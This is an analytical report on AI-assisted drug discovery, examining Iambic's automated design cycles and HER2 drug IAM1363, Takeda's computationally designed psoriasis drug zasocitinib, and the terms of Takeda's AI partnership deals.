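### One week in the laboratory

Each cycle begins with a target profile, a list of the properties the drug should have. Iambic says it tests alternative profiles in parallel. For the bowel-disease pill, one profile might describe a drug that stays in the gut, and another a drug that reaches inflamed tissue through the blood.

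Chemists and software then propose compounds. NeuralPLexer predicts how each might bind, and Enchant predicts its other properties. The team has to combine these predictions into a ranking. A simple method is to multiply the chances that a compound meets each requirement, which is valid if they are independent:

| Compound | Binds tightly enough | Survives the liver | Dissolves well enough | Meets all three |
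|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 30% | 70% | 17% |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | 22% |

Y is the better choice because it has no serious weakness, even though X is better on two of the three properties. A chemist who looked only at binding would make X first.

Machines make the selected compounds. Iambic advertises "nanoscale synthesis of thousands of unique compounds per week", presumably across all its programs. The laboratory can do this with far fewer starting materials, because 50 building blocks of one type and 60 of another can combine into 3,000 products. Some of the preparation is still manual. A job advertised on a site run by the investment firm Coatue involves weighing out 300 to 400 solid samples a week for outside partners and Iambic's own teams.

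A reaction that yields 100 nanomoles, a typical amount for this sort of chemistry, produces only about 40 micrograms of a compound of ordinary molecular weight. That is enough for many tests in small wells, but a rat dosed at 5 milligrams per kilogram needs about 1.25 milligrams, or 30 times as much. The company still relies on chemists at the bench for larger amounts. Another Iambic job advertisement is for someone to make batches of between 10 milligrams and 5 grams, both one at a time and in automated parallel runs.

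The compounds then go through biochemical, metabolic and cellular tests. Purification can delay this stage because reactions leave behind by-products and unused ingredients. An automated laboratory at the University of Toronto saves time by testing binding directly in the crude mixture. But impurities can make a compound look better or worse than it is, so chemists have to remake promising compounds in pure form.

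Finally, automated software passes the results to the models. Iambic fine-tunes Enchant every week on dozens of properties, so results from one batch can influence the next. If blocking one spot on the bowel pill protected it from liver enzymes but weakened its binding, the updated model should rank similar designs lower.

### What a weekly cadence can save

How much time this saves depends on how long a round takes at other companies, which varies. The table assumes that a program needs 30 rounds to get from a hit to a candidate.

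| Time per round | Rounds completed in a year | Time for 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 52 | 7 months |
| 2 weeks | 26 | 14 months |
| 4 weeks | 13 | 28 months |
| 6 weeks | 8 | 41 months |

The slowest case takes close to the 42 months that Paul and colleagues allow for these steps, and a laboratory that completed every round in a week would cut nearly three years from it. Tom Miller's statement that Enchant "is designed to cut years from preclinical development" is therefore plausible for a slow program, though much of the saving would come from the automated laboratory. BioCentury's *Iambic* (2025) describes a two-year path from chemistry to clinic, which can be checked against the company's own lead drug.

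The "weekly cadence" that Iambic (2025) advertises could refer to how often the laboratory starts a batch rather than how long each batch takes. If each compound took three weeks from design to result, a laboratory could start a new batch every week, or 52 a year, but complete only 17 rounds a year in which each design drew on the results of the previous round. However, Iambic promises "new molecular designs to new biological data each week" on its website, which suggests that at least some compounds do go through the whole process in seven days.

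### Where the weekly pace breaks down

Some molecules take too long to make. Machines work best with a few reliable reactions that join ready-made pieces. Changing the core of the bowel pill, for example, might require eight reactions in sequence, which would take more than three weeks at two working days each. Chemists can sometimes adapt such a route for the machines, and Iambic recruits people to do that, but developing the route takes time too.

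Animal studies are also slow. Animals need larger and purer batches, and researchers have to follow them for days or months. If a third of the 30 rounds depended on difficult syntheses or animal results and still took six weeks, the total would be

20 × 1 + 10 × 6 = 80 weeks.

That is about 18 months instead of seven. The ten slow rounds would take up three-quarters of that time, so making the other rounds even faster would save very little.

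Enchant could help most with these slow rounds. If its predictions allowed the team to replace five of them with ordinary weekly rounds, the total would fall from 80 weeks to 55. The same accuracy would save much less time on a test that takes two days. The rat clearance result therefore matters more for Takeda than the kinase scores, even though the evidence for it is weaker. Preclinical safety testing after lead optimization would still take about a year.

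Weekly cycles and better half-life predictions cannot rescue a program with the wrong target. The bowel pill might bind tightly, survive the liver and stay in the blood all day, yet fail in Phase 2 because blocking its target does not reduce inflammation in patients. Iambic claimed in the title of its 2024 press release that Enchant "predicts clinical outcomes", but the human results it reported there concern what the body does to a drug, not whether the drug treats the disease. Version 3 includes clinical trial data and may eventually help predict whether a drug will work. For now, a faster laboratory would get Takeda to Phase 2 sooner and with a better molecule, but Takeda would still be about as uncertain about the target.

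## IAM1363: Iambic's lead cancer drug in patients

Iambic's lead drug, IAM1363, blocks HER2, a protein that doctors have targeted in breast cancer for decades. HER2 is therefore a much better-established target than some Takeda programs may have. IAM1363 is not part of the Takeda agreement, but it is the only drug from Iambic's platform with published results in patients. In October 2025, Iambic reported that tumors had shrunk substantially in 5 of 18 patients.

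### HER2 and its close relative EGFR

HER2 sits in the outer membrane of a cell and passes on signals to grow and divide. About 20 to 25 percent of breast tumors have too much of it, according to the review *Breast cancer brain metastasis*, and some lung and other tumors have a mutated form that is overactive. Antibodies such as trastuzumab attach to the part of HER2 outside the cell. Trastuzumab deruxtecan (T-DXd, sold as Enhertu) also carries a chemotherapy drug into the cell. Pills that target HER2 work on the part inside the cell, a kinase (an enzyme that uses ATP to switch on other proteins). These pills usually block the kinase by occupying the pocket where ATP binds.

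EGFR, a related protein, has a pocket very similar to HER2's. Lapatinib, an early HER2 pill, blocks both proteins, according to the review *Targeted Therapies for Each Subtype of Breast Cancer*. Skin and the lining of the gut need EGFR, so blocking it causes rashes and diarrhea. These side effects can force doctors to keep the dose too low to block HER2 fully.

By the occupancy formula for binding, a pill that binds HER2 ten times more tightly than EGFR would occupy 47 percent of EGFR at a concentration that occupies 90 percent of HER2. If it bound HER2 1,000 times more tightly, it would occupy only 0.9 percent of EGFR. Iambic originally reported that IAM1363 was more than 1,000 times as selective for HER2, and Iambic (2025) raised the figure to more than 5,000 in September 2025. By this formula the increase hardly matters, because EGFR occupancy was already very low. The formula is only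 a rough guide for IAM1363, which binds irreversibly and can occupy more of either protein over time.

IAM1363 also binds a different shape of HER2. Kinases switch between active and inactive shapes. In one inactive shape, called DFG-out, a short stretch of the protein flips over and opens extra space beside the ATP pocket. Drugs that bind this shape are called type II inhibitors, and IAM1363 is the first reported for HER2, according to BioWorld's *Iambic's IAM-1363 shows promise in HER2+ cancers* (2026). Iambic's researchers attribute the drug's strong effect on both normal and mutant HER2, and its weak effect on EGFR, to this way of binding.

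The other design goal was to reach the brain, where HER2-positive breast cancer often spreads. The blood–brain barrier keeps out most large molecules, which gives small ones an advantage. In its announcement of the Jazz agreement, Iambic (2025) said IAM1363 penetrates the brain ten times as well as approved HER2 pills but did not explain how it had measured this. Researchers often use the ratio of the free drug's concentration in the fluid around the brain to its concentration in the blood. A tenfold improvement could raise this ratio from 0.03 to 0.3, or from 0.1 to 1, and the second would be far more useful to patients.

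### What the AI models contributed

In an account of its work with Nvidia, Iambic credits two of its models, NeuralPLexer and OrbNet, which estimates the quantum-mechanical energies of molecules. Iambic also mentioned the discovery of IAM1363 when it announced that NeuralPLexer had been published in a scientific journal. Laboratory work also played a large part. When Iambic (2023), then still called Entos, presented the first animal results, Tom Miller attributed the speed of discovery to combining AI with "high-throughput experimentation". Iambic did not explain in any of these accounts which model led to which feature of the molecule, or how many compounds its chemists made along the way.

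Iambic could not have used its newer models, Enchant and NeuralPLexer2, to discover IAM1363. It finished training Enchant in early 2024, after filing the IND for the drug, although its press releases about IAM1363 describe Enchant as part of the platform. It trained NeuralPLexer2 in October 2023, at least six months after finding the molecule. Its chemists must therefore have used the original NeuralPLexer or an early version of it.

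IAM1363 is therefore stronger evidence about Iambic's chemists, laboratory and older software than about the models the company now uses for Takeda. The newer models may well be better, but so far the evidence for that comes from benchmarks.

### Two years from program start to first patient

Iambic says the program took less than 24 months from launch to clinical studies. It has not given a launch date, but Miller said in April 2023 that the team had found the molecule eight months into the project, so the work must have begun by mid-August 2022. Iambic (2023) announced that it had submitted the IND in December 2023. Mount Sinai's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in HER2 Cancers* lists 25 March 2024 as the start of the trial, so the program took at least 19 months to reach clinical studies.

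The 24-month upper limit is slightly less certain because Buntz (2024), in *Iambic Therapeutics and NVIDIA partner to slash cancer drug development timelines*, reported it a week before the trial's start date. If Iambic was counting to the FDA's clearance of the trial instead of the first dose, the total could be a month or two longer. Either way, the dates fit the two-year path that BioCentury described.

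Iambic compares this with an industry average of six years, which is close to the five and a half years in Paul and colleagues' model. The comparison overstates Iambic's advantage, because several companies already had HER2 pills on the market. Iambic's chemists could study how those drugs bind and use established tests, whereas a team with a new target might spend a year looking for a first hit.

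A fairer comparison starts when chemists first make the molecule. If they made IAM1363 about eight months into the project, it reached its first patient at most 16 months later, about half of Sertkaya and Berger's 31.2-month average for the same stretch.

Iambic saved most of the time in design. It found and optimized the molecule in 8 to 13 months, compared with the 54 months that Paul and colleagues allow. Iambic filed the IND eight months after it presented the molecule as its first clinical candidate in April 2023, and the first dose followed three months later. Those 11 months are close to the 12 that Paul and colleagues allow for preclinical testing.

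### How the trial works

The trial has no comparison group, and every participant knows which drug they are taking. It has four parts, according to the National Cancer Institute's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in HER2 Cancers*. In the first, doctors gave small groups of patients increasing doses, starting at 120 mg a day. The first patient received the drug in March 2024. In June 2025, Iambic (2025) announced that it had finished this part and would continue testing two well-tolerated doses.

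The second part compares those doses in about 40 people, according to Duke Health's *Iambic IAM1363-01 (Cancers with HER2 Alterations)*. It includes patients with brain metastases, mutations in the kinase part of HER2, or lung cancers with extra copies of the HER2 gene.

About 77 patients with specific cancers will then take the selected dose. This part uses a Simon two-stage design, which limits how many people receive a drug that does not work. For example, doctors might treat 12 patients with one type of cancer, stop if fewer than two respond, and otherwise enroll 12 more. In the last part, patients will take IAM1363 with other drugs.

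Iambic has expanded the trial. In 2024 it planned for up to 287 patients at about 20 sites, while *Evaluating IAM1363 for HER2-related cancers* now gives an estimate of 383 patients at 48 sites. The average Phase 1 trial in Sertkaya and Berger's data had 51 participants. IAM1363's trial therefore covers much of what a Phase 2 trial normally would, and Iambic could learn more from it than the Phase 1 label suggests.

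### The results from October 2025

Iambic presented its first patient data at the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) congress in Berlin. Its announcement (Iambic, 2025) covers patients who took at least 960 mg a day, eight times the starting dose. A partial response means the combined diameter of the measured tumors shrank by at least 30 percent.

| Location of measurable tumors | Patients | Partial responses | Response rate | 95% confidence interval |
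|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the brain | 18 | 5 | 28% | 10–53% |
| In the brain | 3 | 1 | 33% | 1–91% |

The patients had already had many treatments, and some of those who responded had previously taken T-DXd and tucatinib, a newer HER2 pill. Tumors at this stage rarely shrink by 30 percent on their own, so the five responses are good evidence that the drug works against some cancers, even without a control group. The response rate is much less certain. Its confidence interval runs from a rate that would probably end development to one that would be excellent for such patients. The brain result shows that the drug can shrink a brain tumor but gives almost no information about how often it does.

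Iambic reported "activity" in six groups: HER2-positive breast and stomach cancers, lung cancers with HER2 mutations, lung cancers with extra copies of the HER2 gene, and certain kidney and ovarian cancers. Five responses outside the brain are too few for each group to have had one, so Iambic was probably also counting smaller reductions in tumor size, or responses at lower doses.

The figures are for each patient's best response, so they include patients whose tumors later grew again. Iambic did not say in its announcement how long the responses lasted, how long doctors had followed the patients, or how many people had taken lower doses.

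The most important missing data are on side effects, because avoiding them was a main reason for designing the drug. In the announcement, Iambic described IAM1363 as safe and tolerable but gave no rates for diarrhea or rash. Patients could take 960 mg a day, which is encouraging because dose escalation would normally have stopped earlier if severe side effects had been common. But even if none of 18 patients had severe diarrhea, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 15 percent.

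Iambic does not appear to have publicly presented newer patient results in 2026, though its prospectus may include some. BioWorld's conference report in March covered the molecule's design and preclinical properties. In October, pharmaphorum still described the drug as in Phase 1.

### Comparison with other HER2 drugs

Other companies have developed HER2 pills that largely spare EGFR. BioWorld reported that the FDA gave accelerated approval in August 2025 to Boehringer Ingelheim's zongertinib for previously treated HER2-mutated lung cancer. Three months later, BioWorld reported the approval of Bayer's sevabertinib for HER2-mutated lung cancer.

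| Treatment | Patients | Earlier treatment | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM1363 | 18 with various cancers | Heavy; T-DXd and tucatinib in some | 28% |
| Zongertinib | 71 with HER2-mutated lung cancer | No HER2 pill or antibody–drug conjugate | 75% |
| Zongertinib | 34 with HER2-mutated lung cancer | An antibody–drug conjugate such as T-DXd | 44% |
| DZD1516 | 23 with HER2-positive breast cancer | Median of seven treatments | 0% |

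The FDA's figures for zongertinib show why comparisons across trials are weak. The drug's response rate was 44 percent in patients who had already received an antibody–drug conjugate and 75 percent in the others. IAM1363's confidence interval includes only the lower figure. Its trial also mixed several cancers, some of which may depend less on HER2. Zongertinib has far better evidence, but these figures don't establish which drug would work better in the same patients.

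DZD1516 is a more revealing comparison because its designers had almost the same goals as Iambic. *Preclinical and clinical activity of DZD1516* reports that free drug was 2.1 times as concentrated in the fluid around the brain as in the blood, which is excellent penetration. At doses up to 250 mg twice a day, no patient had diarrhea or a rash, but the best result in any patient was a tumor that stopped growing. A pill can therefore be selective, reach the brain and avoid EGFR's side effects and still not shrink tumors, which makes IAM1363's five responses an achievement.

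Older pills have shrunk brain tumors in more than one in three patients when combined with other drugs. The 2021 review *Updates on Molecular Targeted Therapies for Intraparenchymal CNS Metastases* gives brain response rates of 38 percent for lapatinib with the chemotherapy drug capecitabine, 35 percent for neratinib with capecitabine, and up to 50 percent for tucatinib with capecitabine and trastuzumab. It found a benefit in the brain only from such combinations. IAM1363's single brain response came when the drug was given alone.

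IAM1363 also faces competition from larger molecules. OncLive's *T-DXd Plus Pertuzumab Improves Outcomes in HER2+ Breast Cancer With Brain Metastases* (2026) describes an exploratory analysis of a Phase 3 trial in patients whose cancer had already spread to the brain. T-DXd with pertuzumab, another antibody, controlled disease in the brain and elsewhere better than an older combination of antibodies and chemotherapy. If more patients get effective treatment for brain tumors early on, Iambic will increasingly have to show that IAM1363 works in people whose cancer has already resisted T-DXd.

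### The Jazz study and the planned registrational trial

Under an agreement with Iambic, Jazz Pharmaceuticals supplies its antibody zanidatamab free of charge, and Iambic tests it with IAM1363 and capecitabine in people with HER2-positive breast cancer who have already had T-DXd. Zanidatamab attaches to two sites on the outside of HER2, while IAM1363 blocks the kinase inside the cell. The combination follows the same plan as tucatinib with trastuzumab and capecitabine, but with a newer pill and antibody.

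Zanidatamab is already approved for bile duct cancer and is in its own Phase 3 trial for breast cancer previously treated with T-DXd, according to Zymeworks (2026), the company that discovered it. Jazz therefore has reason to look for drugs that work well with it, and supplying zanidatamab for a small study is an inexpensive way to do so.

It will be hard to tell how much IAM1363 adds, because the other two drugs can shrink tumors without it. PharmaShots' *ALX Oncology Presents P-I/II Trial Data on Evorpacept Combination* (2026) provides a rough benchmark. Among 24 breast cancer patients who had already taken T-DXd, 33 percent responded to zanidatamab combined with evorpacept, a drug that helps immune cells attack tumors. The rate was 60 percent among the ten with confirmed HER2-positive disease. If the Jazz study reported a 50 percent response rate, IAM1363, capecitabine or stricter testing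 for HER2-positive tumors could explain it.

Iambic is also testing IAM1363 in combination with other cancer drugs. Genomenon's cancer database lists combinations with T-DXd, with trastuzumab plus capecitabine, and with the immunotherapy pembrolizumab, with or without chemotherapy.

Iambic plans to start a registrational trial, meant to support approval, in 2027, before the current trial ends in March 2028. So it would have to choose a dose and a group of patients before all the results are in. Zongertinib's accelerated approval shows that the FDA will sometimes accept response rates from a trial without a control group, but Iambic would need many more patients. If 30 of 100 responded, the confidence interval would run from 21 to 40 percent, less than half as wide as the current one. For breast cancer, where patients have more alternatives, the FDA might well ask for a comparison with an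 existing treatment.

### One drug as a test of the platform

IAM1363 shows that Iambic can design a molecule that patients absorb from a pill and tolerate at a fairly high dose, and that reaches their tumors in sufficient amounts. Many compounds fail in one of these ways, and laboratory and animal tests do not always predict it. Takeda is paying Iambic for this kind of molecular design, so the result is directly relevant to their joint programs.

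IAM1363 is much weaker evidence that AI made the difference. Nobody gave the same project to an equally skilled team without Iambic's models, and other companies reached similar goals with zongertinib and DZD1516. IAM1363 also doesn't test whether Iambic can succeed with an unproven target, because decades of work had already established that blocking HER2 helps patients.

A single success also cannot establish how often a method works. Suppose a reader thinks Iambic's methods produce a drug with clear early activity either 30 percent or 90 percent of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. One success is three times as likely under the higher rate, so after seeing one, the reader should give the higher rate a 75 percent chance of being right. Two more successes would raise that to 96 percent. Takeda could therefore learn more about the platform from Iambic's next two drugs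 than from another small batch of results for IAM1363.

### IAM217 and IAM-C1

IAM217 blocks KIF18A, a motor protein that helps line up chromosomes when a cell divides. Some cancer cells with unstable chromosomes depend on it much more than healthy cells do. Iambic is developing the drug for breast and ovarian cancers. Doctors have far less experience with KIF18A than with HER2, so trials of IAM217 will also test whether KIF18A is a good target.

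IAM-C1 blocks CDK2 and CDK4, two enzymes that drive cell division. Existing breast cancer drugs block CDK4 and CDK6, but tumors can become resistant by relying on CDK2 instead. Blocking CDK6 also reduces blood cell production. pharmaphorum reported that Iambic intends IAM-C1 for hormone-driven breast cancer without excess HER2, and for tumors with extra copies of CCNE1, a gene whose protein activates CDK2.

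Neither drug has moved as quickly as Iambic hoped. When Iambic raised more than $100 million in November 2025, Miller expected both to enter trials "in the near term" (Iambic, 2025), but Iambic did not file the first of the two INDs until October 2026. The CDK2/4 program was already under way when Iambic raised money in 2023, according to BioWorld. Even if Iambic files the IND for IAM-C1 by the end of 2026 as planned, the program will have taken about three years or more, compared with less than two for IAM1363. A shortage of money may have caused some of the delay, but Takeda should not count on two years as Iambic's normal pace.

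## Zasocitinib: a computationally designed drug Takeda took through Phase 3

Takeda already owns zasocitinib, a drug whose designers relied heavily on computers and which is years ahead of IAM1363 in development. It is a once-daily pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system makes skin cells multiply too quickly and form itchy, scaly patches. Nimbus Therapeutics of Boston designed it with Schrödinger, a company that makes molecular simulation software. The drug has since succeeded in three Phase 3 trials.

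### The $4 billion purchase

On 13 December 2022, Takeda agreed to buy the Nimbus subsidiary that owned the drug for $4 billion upfront, plus $1 billion if annual net sales reached $4 billion and another $1 billion if they reached $5 billion (Takeda, 2022). It completed the purchase on 8 February 2023 (Takeda, 2023). This was Takeda's largest purchase of a single drug, according to Endpoints News' *In its largest single-asset purchase ever, Takeda snaps up TYK2 drug*.

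Nimbus had reported positive Phase 2b results two weeks before the announcement, and Takeda's research head, Andy Plump, said the company had seen the data. The trial compared four doses with placebo in 259 patients, according to the review *New and Emerging Oral/Topical Small-Molecule Treatments for Psoriasis*. After 12 weeks, 67 percent of patients on the highest dose, 30 mg, had a drop of at least 75 percent in their Psoriasis Area and Severity Index score (PASI 75), compared with 6 percent on placebo. The review *JAK-STAT pathway-associated skin diseases* reports that 33 percent of patients on that dose had completely clear skin (PASI 100).

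Takeda also knew that the target worked. Three months earlier, the FDA had approved Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), a psoriasis pill that blocks the same protein.

### TYK2 and its relatives

That protein is tyrosine kinase 2, or TYK2, one of four related kinases called JAK proteins, which pass on signals from cytokines, the immune system's messenger molecules. When a cytokine attaches to its receptor on a cell, the receptor brings together two JAK proteins, which then activate proteins that switch genes on or off. TYK2 relays the signal from IL-23, a cytokine central to psoriasis. The other three, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3, regulate a broader range of processes, according to Takeda Canada's *Takeda's Zasocitinib Achieved Significantly Greater Complete Skin Clearance Than Deucravacitinib* (2026).

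Older JAK drugs bind JH1, the part of the protein that catalyzes its chemical reaction. The JH1 pocket is nearly identical in all four JAK proteins, so a drug that blocks one tends to block the others. Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* links this lack of selectivity to heart problems and blood clots.

TYK2 has a second part, JH2, which regulates the first. Zasocitinib binds to an allosteric site on JH2 and keeps TYK2 from passing on signals. JH2 is easier to target selectively because TYK2 has the amino acid alanine where JAK1 has the bulkier isoleucine, which leaves a small hollow that a drug can fill. Bristol Myers Squibb's chemists had already made their compounds more selective by pointing a methyl group into this hollow, according to the review *Probing Allosteric Kinase Modulators as Next Game-Changers in Fighting Neurodegeneration*.

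Another review, *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*, gives zasocitinib a Kd of 0.0038 nanomolar for TYK2 and 4,975 nanomolar for JAK1, a ratio of about 1.3 million. By the occupancy formula, a free concentration of 100 nanomolar would fill practically all TYK2 sites and 2 percent of JAK1 sites.

### Free-energy calculations

Nimbus and Schrödinger used FEP+, Schrödinger's free energy perturbation program, to help choose which compounds to make. The program predicts how a chemical change would affect binding.

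Simulating a drug as it finds its way into a protein usually takes too long. The program instead turns ligand A into ligand B, once inside the protein and once in water. This is impossible in a laboratory, but free energy depends only on the start and end states, so the route between them doesn't matter. The difference in binding free energy is

ΔΔG = ΔG(A→B in protein) − ΔG(A→B in water).

A negative result means that B binds more tightly. The program makes the change in small steps and simulates the moving atoms at each one. In the simplest version of the method, the free energy of a step is

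ΔG = −RT ln⟨e^(−ΔU/RT)⟩.

ΔU is the change in energy when the program switches to the next step without moving any atoms. The angle brackets mean an average over many snapshots, which gives more weight to those with a lower ΔU. If half the snapshots had a ΔU of 0 and half had 1.4 kilocalories per mole, ΔG would be about 0.4 rather than the simple average of 0.7.

Chemists can run the same calculation on related proteins to predict selectivity. Here is an invented example, in which B has one more methyl group than A:

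| Surroundings | Cost of turning A into B (kcal/mol) | ΔΔG (kcal/mol) | Effect on binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 3.0 | – | – |
| TYK2 | 1.6 | −1.4 | About 10 times tighter |
| JAK1 | 4.4 | +1.4 | About 10 times weaker |

The methyl group fits into TYK2's hollow but collides with JAK1's isoleucine, so B is about 100 times more selective than A.

Traditional versions of the method need a reliable starting pose, and they work poorly for ligands without a common core, as *A Relative Binding Free Energy Framework for Structurally Dissimilar Molecules* (Tsai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. These versions are therefore better suited to improving a series of compounds than to finding a new one.

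### From an abandoned candidate to zasocitinib

Nimbus and Schrödinger first tried to block JH1. They drew up 4,000 promising molecules and used FEP+ to predict each one's potency, selectivity and solubility. Chemists made 46 of them, and nine met the requirements for all three properties in laboratory tests. One became a development candidate, but it was only moderately selective over JAK1 and JAK3.

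Around that time, researchers at Bristol Myers Squibb published evidence that a drug could block TYK2 selectively through JH2. The team that would develop zasocitinib dropped its existing candidate and started again. It used docking to screen 2.4 million commercially available compounds against JH2 structures from the Protein Data Bank and found three kinds of hit. It chose one partly because its core resembled a core that Bristol Myers Squibb had published. The team then used FEP+ to guide changes that made the compound more potent and selective, and it had zasocitinib within two years of starting again.

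Software, a competitor's research and the public structures all helped speed up that last stage. The original NeuralPLexer and similar models often put allosteric ligands in the wrong site, but this team already knew where its compounds should bind.

*Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, an article in Schrödinger's own magazine, Extrapolations, reports that the team scored more than 13,000 compounds with FEP+ during the project. It estimates that the same work would have taken more than five years by experiment, which implies about 50 compounds a week. Iambic advertises the synthesis of thousands of compounds a week, so its laboratory might make that many in weeks if the chemistry suited its machines. Schrödinger's method reduces the number of compounds chemists need to make, while Iambic's laboratory also reduces the cost and time of making each one.

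### How much of the design was AI

The methods in Schrödinger's account are overwhelmingly physics-based. FEP+ calculates forces between atoms and simulates their movement, while Iambic's NeuralPLexer and Enchant learn patterns from past measurements. Takeda's program leader, Graham Heap, nevertheless described Schrödinger's contribution as "AI assisted design" in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, and *Advancing therapeutic frontiers* calls the drug "AI-designed".

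Machine learning may have played a small part. The team filtered compounds with quick models of permeability and other properties, some of which could have been statistical. Takeda's 2022 announcement mentions machine learning among Nimbus's methods, but in a general description of the company. Schrödinger does not describe a machine-learning step in the design of zasocitinib, so "computationally designed" is the more accurate label.

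Nimbus's current chief executive, Abbas Kazimi, has raised a similar doubt about the whole field, asking in *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) whether AI is "truly new, or a more compelling description" of older computational methods. He thinks the labels matter less than whether the tools help find better molecules.

The label does matter when Takeda's experience with zasocitinib serves as evidence for Iambic. The drug shows that chemists can trust good predictions enough to make very few compounds, but not that a neural network can make those predictions. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the tests in which newer AI models predicted affinity about as well as FEP+ for four well-studied proteins.

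### Phase 3 results

Takeda tested zasocitinib against placebo and apremilast (Otezla), an older psoriasis pill, in two randomized trials with 693 and 1,108 participants. According to AJMC (2026), between 52 and 61 percent of patients on zasocitinib reached PASI 90, and between about 25 and 33 percent reached PASI 100, meaning completely clear skin. The PASI 100 rates were close to the Phase 2b result.

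Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that up to 93 percent of patients who had responded to zasocitinib by week 24 kept their response through week 52 in the smaller trial and week 40 in the larger. The most common side effects were colds, other upper respiratory infections and acne.

The third trial, LATITUDE Atlas, compared zasocitinib directly with Sotyktu. Takeda announced on 11 June 2026 that zasocitinib had beaten Sotyktu, without giving detailed figures (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*), and presented the full results in September. The trial enrolled 606 adults with moderate to severe psoriasis in eight countries. Participants took either 30 mg of zasocitinib or the usual 6 mg of Sotyktu once a day for 16 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which drug it was.

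| Result at week 16 | Zasocitinib | Sotyktu |
|---|---|---|
| PASI 100 (main measure) | 36.5% | 13.9% |
| PASI 90 | 62.5% | 34.0% |
| Clear skin in the doctor's overall assessment | 43.2% | 18.5% |

At week 16, about 110 patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin (a PASI 100 response), compared with 42 on Sotyktu. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in response rates runs from about 16 to 29 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Doctors would need to treat four or five patients with zasocitinib instead of Sotyktu for one more to have clear skin. Because the trial compared the two drugs directly, it provides much stronger evidence than comparisons between separate trials, such as those available for IAM1363.

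Sixteen weeks may be too short to show either drug's full effect, since response rates for zasocitinib kept rising through week 24 in the earlier trials. It is also too short to establish that zasocitinib avoids the rare heart and clotting problems linked to older JAK drugs. Even if none of the 301 patients on zasocitinib had such a problem, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent.

In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026), Linda Stein Gold, the trial's principal investigator, attributes the better results to greater selectivity and a longer blockade of IL-23. The longer blockade is the more convincing explanation. From blood tests and simulated drug levels, Takeda estimated that zasocitinib inhibits TYK2 by 91 percent over a day and Sotyktu by 24 percent. Both drugs barely affected JAK1 at their usual doses, but selectivity may still have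 helped indirectly by letting Takeda choose a dose that blocks TYK2 all day without blocking related enzymes.

### Regulatory status and sales

No regulator has approved zasocitinib. The FDA accepted Takeda's application for priority review in September 2026 and should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The European Medicines Agency is also reviewing the drug. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, some reports will probably call it the first approved AI-discovered drug. *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* (Dubach, 2026) counted no approved AI-discovered drugs as of February 2026.

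Schrödinger dates its joint work with Nimbus on TYK2 to 2016, so an approval in March 2027 would come about 11 years after that work began, somewhat less than the 13.5 years in Paul and colleagues' model. But Extrapolations reports that TYK2 already met Nimbus's criteria in 2011, and the total would be about 16 years counting from then.

Takeda will owe Nimbus the remaining $2 billion only if zasocitinib sells very well. Its rival Sotyktu had worldwide sales of $291 million in 2025, and zasocitinib would need almost 14 times that to trigger the first payment. Takeda has estimated peak sales of up to $6 billion if regulators approve zasocitinib for every disease in which it is being tested, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*. These include psoriasis, psoriatic arthritis (in Phase 3), and Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis (both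 in Phase 2). The two bowel diseases are important to Takeda because patents on Entyvio, its $6 billion bowel disease drug, expire later this decade.

### Buying a drug and buying discovery work

Takeda bought a finished molecule and its patient data from Nimbus, whereas it is paying Iambic for design work and software to develop drugs that do not yet exist.

| | Zasocitinib | Iambic agreement |
|---|---|---|
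| Evidence for the drug at signing | Phase 2b results in 259 patients | None in patients, as far as is public |
| Payments owed whatever happens next | $4 billion | Upfront, research-cost and technology-access payments of undisclosed size |
| Payments that depend on success | $2 billion, based on sales | Could exceed $1.7 billion, plus royalties |
| Who funded the early research | Nimbus and its investors | Takeda, at least in part |

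A drug with human data costs much more than a program with only a target because it is more likely to be approved and closer to approval. For example, assume that either one would be worth $8 billion on the day of its approval, and apply the 11 percent annual return used earlier. A drug with good Phase 2 results, a 60 percent chance of approval and four years to go is worth about $3.2 billion today. A program with only a target, a 5 percent chance and 13.5 years to go is worth about $98 million. Both figures are before subtracting the cost of the remaining research and trials.

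Takeda could also choose zasocitinib from all the drugs available for acquisition, after seeing which had worked in patients. Companies rarely pay billions for drugs that have failed, so zasocitinib's success is poor evidence of how often computational design produces a good drug. With Iambic, Takeda has to choose and fund programs before it knows which will work.

In return, Takeda should pay less for a success. If there are five programs, Iambic's success-based payments would average $340 million per program, less than a tenth of what Takeda paid upfront for zasocitinib. Takeda would also have to pay for failed programs and royalties. For a drug as successful as Takeda hopes zasocitinib will be, royalties could cost far more than the milestones. A 5 percent royalty on $4 billion in annual sales, for example, would cost $200 million a year, or $2 billion over ten years.

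## Takeda's other AI research: Nabla Bio, shared model training and the reorganization

Iambic is one of at least three companies that use AI to design drugs for Takeda. Nabla Bio, a startup in Cambridge, Massachusetts, designs antibodies and other protein drugs. Insilico Medicine agreed in July 2026 to look for drug candidates across Takeda's research areas. Takeda and four other drugmakers have also trained a structure-prediction model that does much the same job as NeuralPLexer.

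### The two agreements with Nabla Bio

Takeda and Nabla began working together in 2022 and signed a second, multiyear agreement in October 2025, four months before the Iambic deal. According to Nabla Bio (2025), Takeda owes "double-digit millions" of dollars in upfront and research-cost payments, and success-based payments could exceed $1 billion. Nabla uses its AI model, JAM (Joint Atomic Model), in Takeda's early-stage programs. The work includes multispecifics (antibodies that bind more than one target) and antibodies against several targets in parallel.

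These terms resemble Iambic's, but Nabla described the payments that do not depend on success as "double-digit millions", which means $10 million to $99 million, or 1 to 10 percent of a $1 billion headline value. The same share of Iambic's $1.7 billion would be roughly $17 million to $170 million, but this is only a loose guide to what Takeda committed to Iambic, whose agreement also includes software.

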